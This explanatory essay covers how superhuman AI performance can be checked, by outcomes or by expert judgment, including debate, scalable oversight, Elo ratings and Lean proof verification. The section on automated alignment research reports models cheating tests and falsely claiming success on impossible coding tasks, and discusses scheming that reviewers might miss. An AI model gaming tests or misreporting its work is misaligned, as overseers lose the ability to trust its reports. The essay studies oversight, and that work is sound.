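# How superhuman AI performance can be checked: by outcomes or by expert judgment

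## What it takes to check a performance better than our own

Evaluating an AI system means setting it tasks and scoring what it produces. Sometimes the score depends on a fact, such as whether the program won the game, the proof holds or the predicted event happened. When no such fact is available, or it would arrive too late to be useful, experts grade the answer. Both methods work reasonably well while the system is weaker than the people who evaluate it. They no longer work equally well once the system is stronger, as it already is in chess, Go and a growing number of other tasks.

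In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim illustrates the difficulty with chess. In 1970, a program called Mac Hack VI could play decently and win some tournaments, but it was no match for a grandmaster. Suppose an evaluator had then measured progress by asking grandmasters to grade the moves that programs chose. Manheim thinks this method would have worked for decades, since the programs with the best grades would have been roughly the strongest. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters play don't always win. A decade later, engines were better than the best humans, and human grades would have been useless for measuring progress.

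The grades in this story measure agreement with grandmasters, which rises with a program's strength until it reaches their level. After that, the program loses marks for strong moves that no grandmaster would have chosen, so its score may level off or even fall as it improves, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the grades alone that anything was wrong. Chess escaped this problem because programs can play one another under rules that decide who won. The usual rating counts only those results and, as ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* points out, ignores how good the moves were. Chess programs now grade human players. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* describes how researchers use engines to estimate the quality of individual moves from 125 years of professional play.

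### Ground truth, checkers and proxies

Ground truth is a fact that an evaluator scores an answer against and that does not depend on any judge's opinion of the answer, such as the result of a chess game. Expert judgment is a score that people who know the field give without an independent fact to check it against, such as the grandmasters' grades. A checker is the rule, program, event, experiment or person that gives the verdict on an answer. A proxy is something measurable used in place of the quality one cares about, as the grandmasters' approval was used in place of playing strength.

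AI developers often use "ground truth" more loosely. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) defines it as information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence, but notes that in AI the term refers to the labels in a data set, which developers have considerable latitude to construct. A biopsy result and the majority opinion of a panel of doctors can both be called ground truth. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term this way in one comparison, where it means the label that most human raters chose. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) more carefully reserves the word "oracle" for the true labels, which the evaluator may never see, and treats pooled human annotations as a substitute for them. The loose usage does little harm while systems are weak. But when a system may be better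 than its labellers, treating their labels as ground truth assumes the answer to the question being tested, because every disagreement counts as the system's mistake.

It also helps to distinguish the checker from the ground truth. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to explain how they define correctness, how they check it, and how it relates to any ground truth. A task can have a ground truth but no adequate checker. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that no human can determine whether a particular move by a superhuman chess engine was correct, even though anyone can see whether the engine won. The move has a true value under perfect play, but nobody can look it up.

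One proposal is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which partly avoids the need to know the correct answers. For some related inputs, we know how the true answers must be related even when nobody knows the answers themselves. For example, a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A violation proves that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though it does not reveal which. Passing the test does not prove that the forecasts are right, which limits the method considerably. Burden (2024) objects in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a model with a consistent false belief passes every such test.

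The grandmaster method, meanwhile, is still in use. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) asks whether a scientist would trust an agent's solution in place of their own, and applies one of two rules. Where labelled ground truth exists, the evaluators score both the agent and the scientist against it, and the agent passes if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist),

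where ε is a small tolerance. Where no ground truth exists, the scientist's solution becomes the reference, and the agent passes if none of its outputs differs from the scientist's by more than ε. An agent that is much better than the scientist passes under the first rule, and its score shows the margin. Under the second rule the same agent fails as soon as its improvement exceeds ε. This is a reasonable design for agents that are still trying to match a scientist, which is what the study set out to test, but it has no way of recording that an agent has gone past one.

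### Better, and by how much

"Superhuman" is used loosely. Burden lists four meanings: better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or the whole of humanity working together. Manheim requires performance "far better than the top humans". The most useful definition here is better at a task than the best human experts at that task, because an expert's grade is no longer authoritative at that point. This definition doesn't specify how much better the AI must be, which is a separate question.

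The definition also requires somebody to name the task. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate $5 but subhuman at getting them to join a monastery. Both are persuasion, so calling a system superhuman at persuasion means almost nothing unless we name the act.

Evaluators can show that a system is better than people only if their checker does not reward resemblance to people. To show how much better it is, they also need a test that the best performers cannot max out, scored on a scale where the size of a gap in scores reflects the size of the gap in ability. Evaluators often have such a checker but no such test. Manheim notes that the strongest systems and the strongest humans may both get perfect scores in contest mathematics, so the contest cannot show which is better. Similarly, Burden notes that two systems that each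 score 99% may not be equally capable if the test discriminates poorly among high performers. Self-driving cars are a less obvious example. Accident counts can show that they are safer than human drivers, but because the cars keep to the speed limit, the counts do not show whether they would remain safer at much higher speeds.

The problem with scales is harder to solve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that claims about the size of an improvement need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Test scores lack this property. Someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly is not 50% more able than someone who answers four, because the two extra questions may have been trivial or extremely hard.

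Superhuman performance is easier to measure in chess than in most fields because chess has a single scale that extends above the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places that range between about 800 and 2,882 points. Outside competitive games, Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends optimization problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. These may have a human baseline, but measurement can continue past it. If a system's program runs ten times faster than an expert's version, the gain in speed is clear, but it doesn't show that the system is ten times as skilled as the expert.

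### What pushes a field towards expert judgment

Evaluators still rely on graders, although ground truth is much more robust, because they often cannot score a decision by its result. This is an old problem, and it applies to people as much as to machines. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, responds to economists who held that people would learn from experience to decide correctly. It argues that such learning needs accurate and immediate feedback, which managers, entrepreneurs and politicians commonly lack. The reasons it gives for why feedback fails apply equally to an evaluator who tries to judge a decision by its outcome.

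One difficulty is that outcomes can take years to appear. A company that hires somebody would like to know how well that person will work over many years. An AI tool that screens applicants has to be evaluated sooner, and Lebovitz and colleagues report that the popular standard for such tools is whether the candidate passed all the interviews. That result is a proxy for later performance, and using it makes the check depend on the interviewers' judgment again. Evaluators could in principle wait until the careers have run their course, but by then the tool will be long out of date.

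Outcomes are also noisy, meaning that chance can hide the quality of a decision. Tversky and Kahneman single out low-probability outcomes as especially troublesome. Suppose a careful driver has a 1% chance of an accident in a given year and a careless driver has a 2% chance. After one year, their records will be identical about 97% of the time, and when they differ, the careless driver will have the better record in about a third of cases. Comparing many thousands of careful and careless drivers would make the difference clear. But Tversky and Kahneman add that most important decisions are unique, which leaves no repeated outcomes to average.

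A third obstacle is that nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. A commuter who takes the back roads and gets home in forty minutes never finds out how long the main road would have taken. Sometimes the decision removes the evidence. Fluri and colleagues mention the prediction that a suspect will commit another crime, which nobody can verify if the court jails the suspect because of it. More data of the same kind does not help, but an experiment that randomly assigns many similar cases to one choice or the other does, because the difference between the groups estimates the average effect of the choice. Such experiments are possible with commuters and advertisements, but hardly ever with wars or mergers.

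Finally, people may disagree about what counts as success. When a town closes its high street to cars, shopkeepers, cyclists and nearby residents can agree on every traffic count and sales figure and still disagree about whether the closure worked. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that this is normal in social policy. They wrote that policies "cannot be meaningfully correct or false" because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure them by. That may be too strong, since a policy can fail by everyone's standard, but time, repetition and experiment don't resolve disagreement about the standard itself. Researchers sometimes call tasks without agreed criteria fuzzy and tasks with them crisp.

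The case for expert judgment is strongest in such fields, because they offer no fact that someone could collect instead of asking an expert. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) defends expert judgment on roughly these grounds. The paper describes automatic graders of political content, calibrated to expert consensus on neutrality and source quality, and argues that structured expert reasoning captures distinctions that neither crowds of raters nor a model's self-assessment can reproduce. This is a persuasive argument for choosing experts as judges, but the graders are still limited by the experts' consensus. If an answer were more balanced than that consensus, a grader would have no basis for scoring it higher.

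Most evaluators facing these obstacles settle for a proxy. Burden invokes Goodhart's law, under which such a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He imagines a system that is meant to detect whether a film review is favourable but has no understanding of reviews. It identifies the film, looks up the average rating online, and answers "positive" if the rating is high enough. It could score quite well even if every label in the test were correct.

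### How the fields compare

The table classifies eight kinds of task by what determines whether a performance was good, and by how much delay, noise and the lack of a counterfactual make that hard to tell. The entries are rough and describe the typical case.

| Task | Checker | Delay | Noise | Need for a counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | The rules of the game | Minutes to hours | Low over many games | None |
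| Formal proofs | A proof-checking program | Seconds to hours | None | None |
| Software tests | A program that runs the code and compares outputs | Seconds to hours | Usually low | None |
| Resolved forecasts | The event | Days to years | High for one forecast, lower over many | None, unless the forecast is conditional on a choice |
| Persuasion | A randomized experiment | Minutes for a stated opinion, months for a lasting change | High for one person, lower over a large group | Yes; a control group supplies it on average |
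| Research taste | Peers; later, the success of the work | Months to decades | High | Yes: what the rejected projects would have found |
| Business strategy | Executives and investors; later, profits | Years | High, with few repetitions | Yes, and rarely available |
| Policy advice | Experts and officials; later, social statistics | Years to decades | High, with few repetitions | Yes, and rarely available |

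No single line divides the tasks that outcomes can settle from the tasks that need judges, because the line falls in a different place in each column. A ten-year forecast takes as long to check as some business strategies, but the event will settle it without anyone's opinion and without a comparison to what would otherwise have happened. Persuasion does need that comparison, as policy advice does, but an experiment on persuasion can be finished in an afternoon and yields a number. Research taste is also hard to place because the way it is checked changes over time. Peers judge the proposal, and the results may show years later that they were wrong.

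Each row also combines tasks that have to be checked in different ways. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) shows that even within one hospital's radiology department, a biopsy can settle some diagnostic tasks while others have no absolute measure. The same is true of policy advice. An adviser who recommends a tax cut may say that inflation will stay below 3% next year, that the cut will cause any extra growth, and that it is fair. Published statistics will settle the inflation forecast. The claim about growth needs a comparison with a year in which the government did not cut the tax, and statistics cannot settle the claim about fairness. Some parts of business strategy can be checked too. An online shop can show two prices to randomly chosen visitors and count the sales, but it cannot test its decision to enter a new country this way.

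## Arguments about when checking is easier than doing

People who cannot solve a problem can often recognise a solution. For example, someone who cannot solve a Sudoku can check that a finished grid is correct. If this were true of every task, it would hardly matter that a system was better than its judges. Researchers disagree about how many tasks are like this. The clearest version of the idea comes from computer science.

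### Problems with short certificates

Complexity theory studies how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains the field's two best-known classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly, although finding one may take a long time. "Quickly" means that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Formally, both classes contain yes-or-no questions, and a question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly.

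One example is the question of whether a given Sudoku grid can be completed. A puzzle with 30 printed digits has 51 empty cells, and there are more than 10⁴⁸ ways to fill them with digits. The certificate is a finished grid. The checker confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, and that the printed digits are unchanged. A 100-by-100 grid filled with the numbers 1 to 100 has 300 such groups, which a computer can check in a moment. No known method is sure to solve every grid of that size in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for Sudoku grids of every size, because one would make P and NP the same class, but nobody has proved it.

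The certificate helps only when the answer is "yes". If somebody claims that a grid cannot be completed, no known kind of short evidence can prove it in every case, and the checker may have to repeat the whole search. Claims that something is absent, such as a claim that a program has no bugs, are often hard to check for the same reason.

Language models that check answers by reasoning about them show a similar gap. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how much models gain on different tasks from having a model check the solutions. The gains were higher on Sudoku and 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, than on matrix multiplication. The paper attributes this to the lack of a shortcut for checking a matrix product, but computer programs do have one. A program can multiply both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compare the results, which takes far less work than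 redoing the multiplication and, after a few repetitions, almost never misses an error. So how easy a task is to check depends partly on whether anyone has found a shortcut and whether the checker uses it.

All of this assumes a formally stated problem. The rules of Sudoku define exactly which grids are solutions, but there are no such rules for judging a letter of condolence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) relates kinds of task to P and NP and shows that the analogy stops where people disagree about which answers are right. On such tasks, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate, however much computing power it has. If half the readers of a letter find it warm and the other half find it cloying, either verdict is wrong for half of them.

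### Verifier's law

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the gap between checking and solving into a prediction. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Anyone who has a good checker therefore also has a training signal. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

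- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the checker at once.
- Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can check that the small hexagons do not overlap and then measure the large one, so every attempt gets an exact score within moments. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best, works on problems of this kind. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

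He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save a programmer from reading the code. An answer key exists only if somebody has already found the answer, so it can't be used to check a superhuman system's work on problems that no person can solve. But people can write tests for what a program should do even when nobody knows how to write it.

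Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly writes that ordinary software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. He therefore expects fast progress in mathematics and code, possibly beyond the level of top experts, and slower progress in creative and strategic work.

The record of AI benchmarks fits this picture, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured progress where checking was easy, and they know much less about progress elsewhere. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* tested twelve models, released over three years, on reproducing the same piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly, but a finer measure would have shown steady improvement years earlier. The first models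 did so badly that a pass-or-fail check would have had nothing to grade, and the task would have looked uncheckable. This is only one task, but it suggests that a task can look uncheckable simply because no system is good at it yet.

The law is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that an unsolved task was not solvable. It leaves open how much of the skill a system learns on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are not checkable.

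### The dispute over whether checking is easier in general

Leike (2023) made a much broader claim in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people might oversee AI systems that outperform them. He called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and a customer can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. Leike allowed for exceptions in cryptography but thought the principle held for academic research.

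Critics reply that this intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition, so it shows only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, is trivial, since a program that prints one word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. Wei gives more everyday examples. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, though it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

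One objection to the halting example was that it compares two different jobs, since the writer can choose any program while the checker must assess whatever program he is given. Another was that the checker can require a proof that the program halts and reject any program whose proof he cannot follow. The same remedy works for a number made by multiplying two large primes. Other people would find it very hard to discover that the number has this form, but whoever made it can show them the primes.

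This is a good answer for someone buying programs, but it is less helpful for measuring ability, because a judge who rejects whatever he cannot follow will reject some of the best work of a system better than he is. The grandmasters in Manheim's example would have marked down strong moves they did not understand for the same reason.

The critics' more serious point is that checking can be harder than doing when the person who did the work may have hidden flaws in it. A programmer can write secure software by using methods she understands, but someone reviewing a stranger's software has to rule out every weakness the stranger might have hidden. Many websites avoid this problem by not letting users post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because confirming that it is harmless is hard. They instead accept a simpler format that cannot express anything dangerous.

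Defenders of the principle answer that a weakness is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. If Alice says that a program has a security hole, she can prove it by breaking in. Leike makes the same argument about bugs. A person who reads a large body of code will miss many of them, but if a second AI system identifies the line and the input that makes it fail, the person can check that claim fairly easily. The person can then review a series of specific claims, each with evidence that can be checked, instead of searching all the code for anything that might be wrong.

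However, the series never proves that the code is safe. When the second system stops reporting bugs, there may still be some it cannot find. Critics add that a flaw subtle enough to fool everybody would not appear in anyone's list of counterexamples, so the shortage of known cases proves little. The best reply is that difficulty comes in degrees. If undetectable flaws were common, one would expect to see many that take an expert ten hours to confirm, and some that take a hundred. One defender looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that lay people could recognise the tricks quickly once somebody had explained them. That is only an impression, but researchers could measure how long people take to confirm such flaws, and the results would do more to settle the dispute than another thought experiment.

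Another argument uses the example of a person shopping for the refrigerator that is best by her own long-term values. She cannot write down a test that only the best refrigerator for her would pass. A mathematical proof would not help either, because it would rest on assumptions about her values, and she does not know her values well enough to judge those assumptions. One commenter objected that this has nothing to do with computational complexity. If she could write down a formula that scored any refrigerator, a computer could score every model in the shop in a second and pick the best, but she has no such formula. This objection seems correct, so we cannot use theorems about P and NP to determine whether choosing refrigerators, or policies, is easy to check.

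Other defenders said that judging a refrigerator is still far easier than building one. This is true, but the two sides are partly defending different claims. One is that checking is easier than doing, and the other is that checking is easy. The first is enough for a customer, because a refrigerator with a flaw she never noticed is still better than one she could have built herself. An evaluator needs something closer to the second, because his verdicts can be wrong even when checking is easier than doing the task.

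Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models check each other's work. They used 15 models, each as both a solver and a checker, on several thousand problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The problems had known answers, which were hidden from the checkers. For most problems, each checker judged four correct and four incorrect solutions from every solver. Checkers were better at recognising correct solutions when the problem was easy, and much worse at rejecting incorrect solutions when these came from a strong solver. Better checkers gave steadily better results on problems of medium difficulty. On easy and hard problems there was no such steady gain, and a strong checker was sometimes hardly more useful than a weak one.

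Better solvers in this experiment made mistakes that were harder to see, without any attempt to deceive. The models were small or are now old, and people had already solved every problem, so we can't estimate from these results how fast detection would decline above the human level. But the results are evidence against the hope that errors stay equally visible as a system improves.

### How a weak judge can check a stronger prover

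Theorists have known since the 1980s that a weak checker can do better by asking questions than by reading a finished answer. In an interactive proof, the checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls he cannot tell apart, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls really differ in colour, the friend always knows. If they are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give the man very good evidence of a difference he cannot see.

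In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed supervising AI through debate, in which two provers argue against each other before a judge. Chess shows why this may help. Suppose one AI claims that White can force checkmate within five moves. To check this directly, a judge would have to consider about 30 legal replies at each of Black's four turns, or 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. In a debate, a second AI plays Black and picks the replies it thinks will refute the claim. The judge needs to know only the rules of chess to follow this single line of at most nine moves and see whether it ends in checkmate. If both AIs play well enough, it will do so only when the claim is true.

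In theory, a judge who reads one finished argument can check answers to problems in NP. If the judge instead hears a debate in which both sides play perfectly, the same computing power is enough to reach correct verdicts on every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

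But the judge must be able to recognise checkmate at the end. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a UK AI Security Institute paper that Irving co-wrote, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that debate and similar methods assume that one person can judge each small part of a question clearly and correctly. Suppose two AIs debate whether a trade treaty will help a poor country, and they narrow their dispute to whether a study of another country's tariffs is relevant. If economists disagree about that too, narrowing the dispute has not produced a question the judge can settle. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting up a question is still useful as long as the parts are easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is so in the research that concerns them.

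They also raise a problem with putting the parts back together. A debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, in which one false step makes the conclusion fail. But much real evidence consists of many uncertain findings. Each shifts the odds a little, by an amount that depends on the others, so nobody can refute the case by pointing to a single step.

Leike describes another way to extend what judges can evaluate. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate alone, then use it to help them evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. He acknowledges that it becomes difficult to know when to trust the assistant, since in later rounds it does work that people cannot evaluate directly. To test whether an assistant helps, he suggests planting a flaw in an answer and randomly showing either the original or the flawed version to judges, only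 some of whom have an assistant. In an experiment with summaries, people who saw critiques written by a model found more flaws. Planting the flaws lets experimenters know which version contains the added flaw, but Leike concedes that the flaws people plant may not be hard to find.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, such as proving a theorem, to fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Fuzzy tasks can still be easy to judge. People are very good at recognizing pictures of buses, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. Problems arise on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether,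 so a panel of them would have confidently marked down an essay that denied it.

Physics recovered from that error because later experiments exposed it. The paper's argument is about research on whether an advanced AI is safe to deploy, where errors may not be exposed in time. If AI agents increasingly do that research, people will have to judge whether it shows that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). They cannot find out by deploying the system, because a mistake could be catastrophic. They have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and judging what those proxies show is a fuzzy task.

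Errors can also come from combining the evidence. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 10% chance of missing it. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss it, the chance is about 5%. Each study could be sound by its own standards, and a conclusion that assumed independence would still be far too confident.

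Human researchers make such mistakes too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect that AI agents' mistakes will be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and copies of one model are likely to share them. The agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read, and some of it may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

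Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from AI developers as evidence that errors already occur. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Models do sometimes pass off bad work as good, but the developers caught these cases. The rate of errors that nobody catches is much harder to measure, so this part of the argument relies more on reasoning about training than on data.

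The same reasoning explains why "hard to verify" is too broad a label. Some tasks are merely expensive to check. A careful audit of a large program may take a team of experts several months, but the developer who pays for it gets reliable information. Other tasks are hard to check only for now. For example, a business strategy memo may make predictions that will have come true or failed in six months. *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths* lists further features that make academic work easier to judge, including fast feedback, easy replication, less dependence on values and fewer sources with a motive to deceive. Several of these depend partly on money and effort, since somebody can fund a replication or collect better data.

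More effort of the same kind does not help when judgment is systematically wrong. Suppose reviewers are independently right 70% of the time about whether a piece of work is sound. The majority verdict of 25 such reviewers is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose the work contains a kind of mistake that people tend to overlook, and each reviewer is right only 40% of the time. The majority of 25 is then right only about 15% of the time, which is worse than asking one reviewer, and with many more reviewers it would almost always be wrong.

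## Games and formal proofs, where fixed rules give the verdict

The rules of chess determine who won a game, however strong the players are. A computer can similarly check a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Evaluators can therefore show that a system is better than people more convincingly in these fields than almost anywhere else, though it is easy to read too much into the results.

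### Measuring strength above the human range

The Elo system converts the results of games into ratings. A player whose rating is D points above his opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If D is 0, E is 50%. If D is 50, then 10^(−50/400) is about 0.75, so E is 1/1.75, or 57%.

Confirming a small lead takes many games. Suppose the stronger player's expected score is 57% and no games are drawn. After n games, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.98/√n on either side of the observed score, so the interval around an observed 57% excludes equality only after about 190 games. Even then, the stronger player has only about an even chance of scoring 57% or better, so an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of a clear result needs nearly 400 games.

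Large rating leads are hard to measure because the stronger player wins almost every game. The expected score E is 1/1.01, or 99%, with a lead of 800 points and 99.7% with a lead of 1,000. If there are no draws, a chess engine 800 points above the world champion wins all ten games of a match about 90% of the time, and one 1,000 points above him does so about 97% of the time. A score of ten to nil is therefore very weak evidence of which engine he was playing. Manheim notes that a grandmaster playing an engine couldn't necessarily tell whether it was slightly or vastly better than him.

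Evaluators avoid this problem by having engines play each other. Suppose engine A wins ten games for every one it loses to the champion, engine B does the same against A, and engine C does the same against B. Odds of ten to one correspond to a rating lead of 400 points, so C's rating is 1,200 points above the champion's, although the two have never played each other. In each match, the weaker side wins often enough for evaluators to measure the gap. But C's lead over the champion is a prediction that assumes the gaps can be added.

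Chess engines passed the human range gradually. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. Six games are far too few to show that it was the stronger player, and according to Manheim, engines took about another decade to pull clearly ahead. The change was much faster in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. The following year, its successor AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to 0. In the Elo formula, no finite rating difference gives an expected score of 100%, so measuring the gap between the two programs requires games against programs of intermediate strength.

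### Strong players with exploitable weaknesses

The assumption that gaps can be added fails badly in some cases. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. They were otherwise weak players and won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

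Under the Elo formula, a 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points. Adding this to KataGo's lead over human players would rate the attackers far above any human, but a decent amateur could beat them. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock, paper, scissors. No set of ratings can represent these results, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle.

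An Elo rating therefore describes how a player does against a particular pool of opponents. KataGo's rating still correctly predicts that KataGo will beat a professional who plays normally. Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is to make such predictions, and asks whether a chess program that could defeat a world champion but lose to an amateur would be "good at chess". The answer depends on who its opponents will be. The average result is a good guide if nobody is looking for the program's weaknesses, but if somebody has a motive to find them, the evaluator also needs to know how the program does against opponents trained to beat it.

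Adding such opponents to the pool helps, but it can't rule out undiscovered weaknesses, because the rules of Go determine only who won each game. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo that had trained against their method, and the core weakness persisted.

A system's score also depends on its computing resources and supporting software. A chess engine gets stronger with more time per move or a faster computer. Language models play through a harness, the software that shows them the state of a game, passes on their moves and manages what they remember. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles like small video games, whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with another that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The foundation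 published both scores on the same day.

Both scores are correct, but the 62.7% is fairer for comparing different developers' models, because the standard harness is the same for all of them. The 99.9% is more relevant to what Astra can do when users give it a good harness. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should treat a score from a plain harness as a lower bound, because users may later find a better harness.

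### How a program checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language and skip steps that they expect other experts to fill in, even though a proof is supposed to leave no room for opinion. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a series on AI and mathematics, explains that a formal proof reduces every line of an argument to steps so basic that a computer can check each one. The software that does this is called a proof assistant. One of the most widely used is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

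Consider the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean checks a proof of it in the following way:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's language. The statement relies on a definition of "even", such as: a number n is even if there is a whole number k for which k + k = n.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof. Here, if the two numbers are a + a and b + b, the proof offers a + b as half of their sum.
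3. Lean expands this into a complete proof, in which every step applies a basic rule of logic, a definition or a theorem that somebody has already proved. These steps include the rearrangement of (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b).
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If any step breaks a rule, the kernel rejects the proof.

The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains that this works because a mathematical statement can be treated as a type in a programming language and its proof as a program of that type. A type specifies what a program takes in and what it returns. The proof above is a program that takes two even numbers and half of each, and returns their sum and half of that sum. The kernel confirms that the program returns what the theorem requires.

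The kernel can check a proof without being able to find one. The system that writes the proof can be far more capable than the kernel, and it can also be unreliable or deceptive, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. Users still have to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms, which are the statements that Lean accepts without proof, but this is much less to trust than a thousand pages of argument. They also have to check that the author hasn't added an axiom or used "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean temporarily accept a claim without proof.

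### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel can't tell whether the statement in Lean is the one its author had in mind. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct formal version says that for every such number n there are numbers p and q such that

p is prime, and q is prime, and p + q = n.

Now suppose that someone writes this instead:

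if p is prime and q is prime, then p + q = n.

This version is trivial to prove by choosing 4 for both p and q, whatever n is. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" part is false, which in logic makes the whole conditional true. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, and someone careless could then announce that a computer had verified Goldbach's conjecture. In Lean's notation, the main difference is that this version has an arrow where the correct one has an "and".

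A mathematician who read the formal statement would notice this mistake quickly. Mistakes are harder to notice in a statement that relies on dozens of new definitions, because any of them could be wrong. That is why Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, warns against treating the label "Lean-verified" as conclusive. Someone still has to check whether the exact statement and its assumptions capture the intended claim.

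Klainerman's example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved it by constructing a flow that breaks down after a finite time. Klainerman points out that this flow involves a specially designed external force, and he considers the case without one more important. The official description of the prize problem allows a force, so the theorem may well qualify. Even so, it may not answer the question many mathematicians cared about, and a proof checker cannot determine which question is the right one to ask.

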